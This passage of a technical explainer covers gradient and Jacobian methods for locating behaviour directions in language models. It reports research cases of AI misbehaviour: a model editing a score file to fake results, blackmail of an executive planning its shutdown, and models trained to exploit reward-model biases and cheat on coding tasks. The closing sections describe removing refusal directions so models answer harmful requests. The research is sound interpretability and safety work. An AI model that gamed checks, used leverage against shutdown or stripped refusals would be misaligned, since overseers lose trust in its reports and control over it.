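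A gradient is hard to interpret as a list of 2,304 numbers. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these vectors, called features, correspond to a recognisable topic. The researchers ranked the features by their dot product with the gradient, summed over the prompt's tokens.

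They wrote three harmless requests close to the border of what Gemma would refuse, and Gemma answered all three. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features included sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the most negative ones included social gestures, farewells and greetings. The top features included death and infectious disease for a question about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and scams, fakes and concealment for a question about getting a client to pay for a service. Adding one of these features at layer 5, on the prompt tokens only, could make Gemma refuse, and the refusal reflected the feature. With the scam feature, Gemma declined to explain how to scam people. On the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal score.

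The gradient at layer 5 therefore found directions with a real effect ten layers later, which is good evidence for the method. It is weaker evidence about what normally determines whether Gemma refuses, because the model had answered all three prompts. The top features are ones that would lead to a refusal if they were stronger. Adding the scam feature arguably turns the prompt into a different request, which the model then refuses for the usual reasons. To explain an actual refusal, one would multiply each feature's dot product by how active the feature is on a prompt that the model refuses. The researchers suspected that the gradient would be less informative on such prompts, because the refusal score would already be near its ceiling. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and three handwritten prompts are too few to show how often the method gives readable results.

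### A toxic subspace from many gradients

Because the gradient differs from prompt to prompt, finding a direction or subspace for a behaviour across prompts requires combining many gradients. Singh and colleagues did this for toxicity. They took 2,000 prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 from the standard RealToxicityPrompts dataset and had the model continue each one for up to 20 tokens. A classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. They then masked or removed one token at a time and scored the text again. If the score fell by at least 0.5, they labelled the token toxic.

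For each toxic token, Singh and colleagues computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the last-layer activation that produced it, and scaled the gradient to length one. These gradients became the rows of a matrix G. Singular value decomposition of G gives perpendicular unit vectors. The first has the largest possible sum of squared dot products with the rows, the second has the largest sum among vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. They kept the first 1,024 as the columns of a matrix V, so P = VVᵀ projects onto the subspace these vectors span. During generation, they replaced each last-layer activation h with h − βPh, where β sets how much of the projection is subtracted.

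| Model | β | Toxicity, % | Relative change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 50.39 → 31.39 | −38% | 7.71 → 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 39.29 → 25.94 | −34% | 8.96 → 12.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.3 | 50.89 → 36.21 | −29% | 13.35 → 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 54.25 → 53.93 | −1% | 30.01 → 30.16 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, so the increases mean the models got worse at predicting it. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension benchmarks changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. Some of the increase in perplexity is avoidable. When the researchers intervened in Mistral-7B only where a classifier predicted a toxic next token, toxicity fell further, to 28.60%, and perplexity rose only to 8.58.

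A simpler explanation for the negligible effect on GPT-2 Medium than the paper's, which is the limited capacity of small models, is that the subtraction only shortens the activation. GPT-2 Medium's stream has 1,024 coordinates, so 1,024 perpendicular vectors span all of it. P is then the identity matrix, and h − 0.1h is 0.9h, which leaves the ranking of possible next tokens unchanged.

The subspace takes up a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions in Mistral-7B's residual stream. That is a lot for a subspace meant to isolate toxicity, and some of the effect of removing it may come from general disruption to the model. A useful control would be to build a subspace of the same size from the gradients of harmless tokens and remove it at the same strength.

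### What a last-layer gradient isolates

At the last layer there are no further layers to pull back through, and the gradient has an exact formula. Let W be the unembedding matrix, with one row u_k for each token k, so that the logits are z = Wh. The log-probability of token t is z_t − log Σ_k exp(z_k). Its gradient with respect to z is e_t − p, where e_t has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and p lists the model's probabilities. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

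g = Wᵀ(e_t − p) = u_t − Σ_k p_k u_k

which is the token's unembedding vector minus the probability-weighted average of all the unembedding vectors. Suppose there are three tokens with vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) and probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is (0.4, 1), so the gradient for the first token is (1.6, −1), which points towards that token and away from its main competitor. (If h is the state before the final normalisation, the gradient must also pass back through that step.)

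Singh and colleagues' subspace therefore consists of combinations of the unembedding vectors of toxic words and of the words that compete with them. The activations affect the gradients only through the word probabilities. Weakening this subspace makes the model less likely to output certain words, but may not change any earlier representation of hostility. In one example from the paper, the prompt ends partway through a claim that a television presenter is "full of" something. The model completed the phrase with a swear word before the intervention and with "it" afterwards. The second completion expresses much the same contempt, but its toxicity score was 0.0007.

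The method largely misses toxicity that doesn't depend on a single word. A veiled threat or an implied insult can consist entirely of words that are innocent on their own. If masking one word at a time never lowers the score by at least 0.5, the text contributes nothing to G. A text with two swear words can also contribute nothing, if either word is enough to keep the score high when the other is masked. Singh and colleagues criticise earlier methods for locating toxicity in individual words. They score whole continuations, but their masking step and last-layer gradient bring the analysis back to individual words.

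One could instead use the log-probability of an entire toxic continuation as the behaviour score and take its gradient with respect to an earlier layer's activation at the end of the prompt. That activation can affect every later token through attention, whereas a last-layer activation affects only the prediction of the token right after it.

### Gradients of a separate predictor

The gradients discussed so far pass through the language model. Another option is to train a separate predictor f to predict the behaviour's label from recorded activations, then take the gradient of f. This gradient shows what the predictor depends on and contains no information about the language model's later layers, so it gives a detection direction. For a linear predictor, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, and the method adds nothing to an ordinary probe. It becomes useful when f is nonlinear and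 its gradient varies between activations.

Simply averaging these gradients can fail. If f(x) = x₁² and the activations are spread evenly around zero, the gradients cancel, even though f depends only on x₁. The average gradient outer product avoids this. It is the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of f along v, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel. The top eigenvector of M is the direction along which this average is largest. Its sign is arbitrary, as with a principal component. Singh and colleagues' decomposition uses the same mathematics, because it keeps the top eigenvectors of GᵀG, a sum of outer products of gradients. But their gradients came from the language model's own output probabilities.

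Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built an algorithm around this matrix, the recursive feature machine:

1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i), a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training examples. The similarity K decreases with the distance √((x − x_i)ᵀM(x − x_i)).
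3. Compute the average gradient outer product of f, and make it the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds.

Each round gives more weight to distances along directions that f depends on, and less to the others. The top eigenvector of the final M is the behaviour direction. A pattern in ordinary neural networks inspired this method. In fully connected networks trained on 121 classification tasks, the average gradient outer product had a median correlation above 0.85 with WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix.

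Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and others applied the algorithm to large language models in a study published in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, they identified and steered 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations. Finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training examples. For the concept "conspiracy theorist", MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a training set of 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things.

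A later comparison suggests that these directions are not clearly better than simpler ones for ordinary steering. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered four models on 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step or writing with positive sentiment. They tried each direction at a fixed strength and at a strength adjusted to each activation by a learned formula. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

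| Direction | Strength | Qwen (7B) | Llama (70B) | Llama (8B) | Llama (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Logistic probe | fixed | 66.3 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| Difference in means | fixed | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Recursive feature machine | adjusted | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Logistic probe | adjusted | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 58.9 |
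| Difference in means | adjusted | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |

The recursive feature machine never came first at a fixed strength, although gaps of a point or two mean little with 50 test prompts per task. It came first or tied for first in every model when the strength was adjusted. Adjusting the strength usually mattered more than the choice of direction. Used as detectors, the recursive feature machine's directions averaged 93% to 97% accuracy across layers, depending on the model, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions.

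If a separate predictor relies on a confound, its gradient will point to that confound. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces, and found that its predictions were most sensitive to the eyes. Giving everyone in the test photographs the same lips lowered accuracy by about 4%, while giving them the same eyes lowered it by 27%. A predictor of toxicity or refusal could likewise depend on topic or phrasing.

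In one negative result for steering, from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the gradient of a probe's score did no better than a random direction at making a model answer correctly. But the difference in means also failed there, and the test was small and used very weak pushes, so the result is little evidence against gradients in particular.

### Local slopes and saturation

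For a push δ of ordinary size, the gradient gives only the first term of the change in the score:

s(h + δ) − s(h) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. One common use of the first term is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing one activation with another without running the model again for each replacement. The theory in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the largest errors where the second-order term dominates.

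In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured second derivatives for steering vectors in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, covering four behaviours that included refusal, sycophancy and toxicity. At each layer tested, they identified the 15 directions with the strongest curvature. The part of a difference-in-means vector that lay in these directions typically made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length. Steering with that part alone moved the behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. Removing it barely changed the vector's direction but improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

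For three of the four behaviours, the whole vector pointed the wrong way at most layers, so the wrong-way result is less striking than it sounds. The improvement after removal is better evidence that strong sensitivity does not guarantee reliable control. Azizi and colleagues explain that later layers greatly amplify small pushes along these directions, but the effect varies with the input because the Jacobian does. A gradient computed on one prompt may therefore be wrong for another. Researchers can average the Jacobian over many prompts before pulling a direction back, or use gradient descent to search for a direction that works across prompts.

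Gradients also fail when the score has levelled off (saturation). The gradient is then close to zero even if the activation was essential to reaching that level. For example, the last-layer formula can be written as g = (1 − p_t)(u_t − ū), where ū is the probability-weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, so the gradient almost vanishes when the model is nearly certain to write token t. Singh and colleagues scale the gradient to length one, which removes the factor 1 − p_t and gives such tokens full weight.

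Attention saturates too. Each attention weight α comes from a softmax over scores, and its derivative with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is tiny when α is near 0 or 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For α = 0.001, a rise of 6.9 brings the weight to 0.5, but extrapolating from the gradient gives only about 0.008. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Edin and colleagues (2026) consider this saturation a major reason why gradient-based attribution fails in language models. They propose computing the softmax's gradient at a higher temperature, as if attention were spread more evenly.

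### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The paper's one-variable example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so x would appear not to matter. But along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in f.

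For a behaviour score s, a baseline activation h′ and an actual activation h, the contribution of coordinate i is

(h_i − h′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(h′ + a(h − h′))/∂h_i da

and the contributions of all the coordinates add up to s(h) − s(h′). As *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains, the path can include regions where the output still changes substantially, even if it is flat around the input. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which requires a gradient computation.

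This could help with prompts that a model already refuses. The baseline might be the average activation on harmless prompts, and the path would then cross the region where the refusal score rises. But the result depends on the baseline, and activations partway along the path may not correspond to any text.

The credit each variable gets also depends on the path. Suppose the score is the smaller of two numbers, which start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 3). On the straight line, the first number is always the smaller, so it gets credit for the whole increase from 0 to 1. If we instead raise the first number to 1 and then the second to 3, the score rises only during the second step, so the second number gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable variables with equal values. This is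 a reasonable convention, but no experiment on the model could show that it is correct.

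## What does a Jacobian averaged over many prompts reveal?

The gradient of a behaviour score on a single prompt depends partly on what that prompt asks for. Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts keeps the effects that recur and reduces the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses such an average to find a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. For any activation, the lens lists words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

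### One direction per token

A small push to the stream at layer l and position t can change the last layer's output at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian lens averages all of these effects:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The average E runs over source positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. The result is one d × d matrix per layer. Computing it takes d backward passes per prompt, one for each coordinate of the output, but reading an activation afterwards is cheap. The readout is

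softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The single matrix J_l takes the place of every layer after l, and every token gets a score.

The row of W_U J_l for token k is J_lᵀu_k, the token's unembedding vector pulled back through the average Jacobian. Because the pullback is linear in the Jacobian, averaging the Jacobians first gives the same result as pulling u_k back on each prompt and then averaging. Ignoring the final normalisation, the row is an average gradient of the token's logit, so it is a sensitivity direction for writing that token at the current position or a later one.

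Suppose, as a made-up example, that a push along some direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 on questions about capitals, "French" by 2 on questions about languages, and "France" by 1 on every prompt. Over four prompts, one about a capital, one about a language and two about neither, the average effects are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.5 for "French" and 1 for "France". The gradient from the capital question alone would link the direction mainly to "Paris", which reflects how that prompt uses the concept. The average links it most strongly to "France", whose logit the direction raises on every prompt.

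The drawback of averaging is that opposite effects cancel. If a push along a direction strongly raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero, even though the direction matters in every context.

### Comparison with the logit lens

The older logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation. This is the same as setting J_l to the identity matrix, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, because the skip path carries the stream forward and few layers remain to change it. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' vectors for the same token were nearly orthogonal in the first third of the layers, and their cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 a little past the middle.

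On one prompt, the model had to get from a planet to its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, showed "red" from early on and ranked "Mars" lower, because it is trained to predict the answer rather than the intermediate steps.

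Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered the concepts more reliably than either alternative, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets. Its vectors also had more influence on the output. On two-step questions, ablating the vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much as ablating the logit lens's vector did. Averaging the Jacobian over ten prompts was enough to beat both alternatives.

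### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has coordinates, so the token vectors are overcomplete and can span the entire stream. One can then write any activation as a combination of them in infinitely many ways, so it would be uninformative to say that an activation lies in their span. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that are combinations of at most k token vectors with no negative coefficients, where k is usually 25 or less.

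For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Setting k = 1 allows only the last description, and the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (−1, 0) has no J-space component, because its nearest point on any of the rays is the origin. The J-space is therefore not a subspace, and no single projector can isolate it.

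In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance of the activations, but it had a disproportionate effect on the output. The researchers tested this with two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They represented the unspoken intermediate concept (here, the spider) by a difference in means, split that vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and separately replaced each part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector. Replacing the J-space component changed the answer to match the new concept on 61% of 90 prompts. Replacing the remainder, which carried most of the variance, did so on 28%, and this rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space coordinates at their original values.

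Some of this advantage follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. The advantage is still striking for a word such as "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

A word can also rank highly in the lens during a task without affecting the model's output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a recognisable language, and swapped the model's vector for that language with the vector for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been among the lens's top words in that task, as in the others.

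### Unspoken words and behaviour

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. Gurnee and colleagues report that "manipulation" was among the top words as the model typed the false values. "Realistic" appeared in the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit. Such examples suggest what to investigate, but the researchers did not alter these directions to see whether the edit depended on them.

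The researchers intervened in a test of Sonnet 4.5 in which the model acts as an email assistant and has an opportunity to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, its top words included "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated the directions for a group of words that describe a situation as artificial. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, takes this as a sign that awareness of the test may have been partly responsible for the original good behaviour. The model still declined on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs, so this awareness was not the only reason.

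The original runs suggest that the ablation did more than stop the model from writing statements like "this is a test" in its reasoning, though that alone could have changed how it went on to reason. About 52 of those runs contained no such statement, and none of the 52 included a blackmail attempt. At the rate seen after ablation, we would expect about four. However, the numbers are small, and the runs without a statement may have differed in other ways.

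The researchers also examined two models that had been trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words at the start of responses to all three kinds of prompt tested, including one with simple arithmetic. Neither word appeared for a baseline model, and the logit lens did not find them in the misbehaving model.

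The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly as it began to answer, but they almost never did in a baseline. These words were already prominent after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore reflect a topic the model had been trained on rather than an intention to cheat.

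A training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence of control. The researchers trained the model to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without asking. In 27 test cases, an agent had fabricated a software bug and the model had to report on progress. The reports' average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after it. Ablating the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. In a second test, on role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Ablating 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23 and also raised the original model's score.

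### Concepts longer than one token

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. In the email test, "blackmail" appeared only as the fragment "black". Many behaviours have no one-word name, and a list of words leaves out how the words are related. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 faced a staged scenario and when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, apparently describing what the model was reading. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 was about to fabricate a bug, where it described what the model was about to do.

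Gurnee and colleagues propose an extension to longer words, the template lens. They collect passages that break off just before a word w, average the activations at the last position to get μ_w, and compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over the passages for all words. This is a regularised discriminant, of the kind used to compare two sets of texts. It is related to the Jacobian lens by a result called Stein's lemma. If the activations x are Gaussian, any smooth function g satisfies

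E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)]

Let g(x) be the probability that the next word is w. The left side is then an average gradient. The right side is a multiple of Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ), because weighting activations by the probability of w and averaging them gives μ_w. If activations are Gaussian, comparing activations and averaging gradients therefore give the same direction, provided the comparison uses the discriminant rather than the plain difference in means. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the match is approximate.

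The template lens identified "blackmail" directly, and in tests on multi-step questions it worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. But researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

### Independent tests

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. One, an interpretability researcher, found the experiments on intermediate concepts convincing and reproduced several results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. The researcher describes the lens as a noisy approximation to the model's working memory, better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The researcher also attributes most of its measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions, because versions that counted only the current position did just slightly better than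 the logit lens.

A replication on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, had a negative result. It used 60 prompts to compare how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would predict next. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the lenses differed by a single rank. Averaging over 150 sequences instead of 30 did not change the result for the small version.

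The choice of measure explains much of this. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but they did not consider this a defect because the lens is meant to show intermediate concepts. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The first few tokens of each sequence probably also contributed, since they can have extreme activations that distort the average. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though it still did worse.

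The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because the lens is supposed to capture what the model will write later. Those five tokens are only a small part of what the lens averages over, but the result is still evidence against any general claim that the lens predicts future output better. The replication did not test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2, or whether changing those concepts changes the answer.

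When a model doesn't mention being tested, nobody knows whether it has recognised the test. To measure this evaluation awareness, Gurnee and colleagues built a score from the lens's probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation", relative to unrelated words. The score agreed well with another interpretability method (AUROC 0.853), but that method could be wrong too.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a test case with a known answer by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it treated a prompt as an evaluation, and to leave evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign appeared in nearly all answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 15% of answers to prompts from real users. Stating in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced the rate to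 under 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They compared 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's output with ten linear probes and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives AUROC for the best version of each method and for the lens score they attribute to Anthropic.

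| Prompts | Lens, best score | Lens, Anthropic score | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The last two datasets are designed to study evaluation awareness, and on one of them every method was near chance. The best of the 22 lens scores had the highest median, but it was selected on these same data, so its true performance is probably lower. The BBH results are also unreliable, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet.

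This does not contradict the blackmail experiment. The sign mostly tracked test-like question formats and had little to do with suspicion about the purpose of a request. A model could respond to a format without representing the word "test" in a form the lens can read. The researchers also computed the lens on the original Qwen model, before the extra training, which may have moved some of the directions. But an auditor using the lens on a new model would not know which of the 22 scores to choose, and the one from Anthropic's work was barely better than guessing.

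### High-gain and low-gain directions

The averaged Jacobian can also show which directions have the largest downstream effect, without reference to particular words. Its singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, gives perpendicular input directions, the columns of V. The diagonal entries of Σ are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks a push along each direction. The matrix J = [[1, 0], [3, 1]], used earlier as a two-coordinate example of pulling back a gradient, turns a push of length 1 along (0.96, 0.29) into one of length 3.3, and a push of length 1 along (−0.29, 0.96) into one of length 0.3.

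Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, found that these factors fall off quickly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so a small number of directions carry most of the average downstream effect. They call the high-gain directions live and the low-gain ones quiet, and project activations onto the live ones:

h_live = V_live V_liveᵀ h

The main experiments kept 1,536 of the 2,304 directions. On 36 classification tasks, probes limited to a few coordinates were more accurate after the projection at both layers tested. On a broader set of 113 tasks, the projection made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20.

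The aim was to train better sparse autoencoders by first removing the part of each activation with low downstream gain, but this worked less well. With a new type of autoencoder that the researchers also designed, the projection consistently improved results on the 36 tasks in only one of the four main settings. Most of the gain over existing autoencoders came from the new design. Comparing the projection with one onto the same number of high-variance directions would help show whether downstream gain is what matters.

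The quiet directions still contribute to the model's predictions. Keeping only the live part of the activation preserved 95% of the model's ability to predict text at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues note that a direction with a low average gain may still matter in particular contexts. This is a serious limitation for research on behaviours such as refusal, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text and a direction that has a large effect only on them could look quiet in the average.

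## Is a behaviour carried by one direction or by several?

Arditi and colleagues found one vector per model whose removal stopped refusals and whose addition caused them. This shows that such a vector exists, but not that it is the only one. Researchers have since found other directions that control refusal, some of them perpendicular to the original, and different kinds of refusal have given different vectors. A model may have several mechanisms for refusing, or a single mechanism may respond to many directions. There may also be only one direction, which each study measures with error.

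### Searching for a direction by gradient descent

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) treat the direction itself as the thing to train. The model's weights stay fixed. The search starts from a random unit vector r and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

- a removal loss, which is low if the model stops refusing harmful requests when r is projected out of the stream;
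- an addition loss, which is low if the model refuses harmless requests when r is added at one layer;
- a retention loss, which is low if projecting out r leaves the model's output probabilities on harmless requests unchanged.

Unlike the gradient of a behaviour score on one prompt, these losses measure the effect of full-sized interventions over many prompts.

In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimised directions was about as effective as removing the difference in means, and adding them was more effective. They also had fewer side effects. Removing the difference in means lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and removing the optimised directions instead reduced this loss by 40% on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference in means, but only to 51.4 with the optimised direction.

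However, the search depended on the earlier method, because the researchers produced the target texts for the removal and addition losses by intervening on the model with the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may make it harder to find distinct mechanisms.

### Concept cones

The same search can look for a whole region of directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N. The combinations

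λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone if every direction in it controls the behaviour. To find one, they apply the three losses both to the basis vectors and to random directions inside the cone, and make the basis perpendicular again after each step. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone on 256 random directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions worked poorly, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell off beyond four dimensions.

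A single mechanism can produce a cone, so finding a cone does not show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose a three-dimensional stream is at (3, 3, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 0, 0) for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the coordinates add up to more than 7. Setting any one coordinate of a harmful request to zero lowers the total from 9 to 6, so the model stops refusing. Adding 8 to any one coordinate of a harmless request makes the model refuse. More generally, removing a unit vector b from a harmful request lowers the total by 3(b₁ + b₂ + b₃)², where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the coordinates of b. If none of them is negative, the total falls by at least 3, so removing any direction in this three-dimensional cone stops the refusal, even though the model computes only one sum. Removing (1, −1, 0)/√2 does not change the total, which illustrates why the definition of a cone excludes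 negative coefficients.

### Perpendicular directions can interact

Removing one direction leaves the stream's component along any perpendicular direction unchanged, but only at that layer. For example, if a later layer adds three times the first coordinate to the second, it turns (2, 1) into (2, 7). If we remove the first coordinate beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged, so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 7.

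In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either direction still reduced the cosine between later activations and the other direction.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. By adding a loss that penalises changes in this similarity, they found several directions that barely affected one another and still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together reduced refusal further, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought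 no such gain. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

The experiments do not fully support this conclusion. In the example with the threshold of 7, removing one coordinate leaves the other two unchanged, and removing two lowers the total more than removing one, yet refusal depends on a single sum. Testing for representational independence does not show whether the same later component reads all the directions.

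### Refusal subspaces in seconds

Cone searches are slow because each step runs the language model forwards and backwards. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) instead uses a recursive feature machine, which needs only recorded activations. Others had steered refusal with only the top eigenvector of the machine's average gradient outer product. Winninger keeps several of the top eigenvectors, and starts the algorithm from a linear probe's direction mixed with the main axes of variance. On a laptop with a graphics processor, this took seconds, compared with hours for the cone search.

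The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered harmfully with one, three or five directions removed. The topic-cluster method computes a separate difference in means for each topic among the harmful prompts.

| Method | Directions removed | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 1 | 65 | 80 | 51 | 7 | 6 |
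| Cone search | 1 | 67 | 76 | 52 | 23 | – |
| Cone search | 5 | 72 | 79 | 56 | 34 | – |
| Topic clusters | 5 | 74 | 79 | 91 | 37 | 12 |
| Gradient outer product | 1 | 77 | 73 | 52 | 20 | 6 |
| Gradient outer product | 3 | 75 | 72 | 83 | 62 | 17 |
| Gradient outer product | 5 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 73 | 19 |

One direction accounts for much of the refusal in the smaller models but little of it in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones. Removing up to ten random directions from the two largest models left their refusal rates unchanged, so general disruption does not explain the effect of removing the extra directions.

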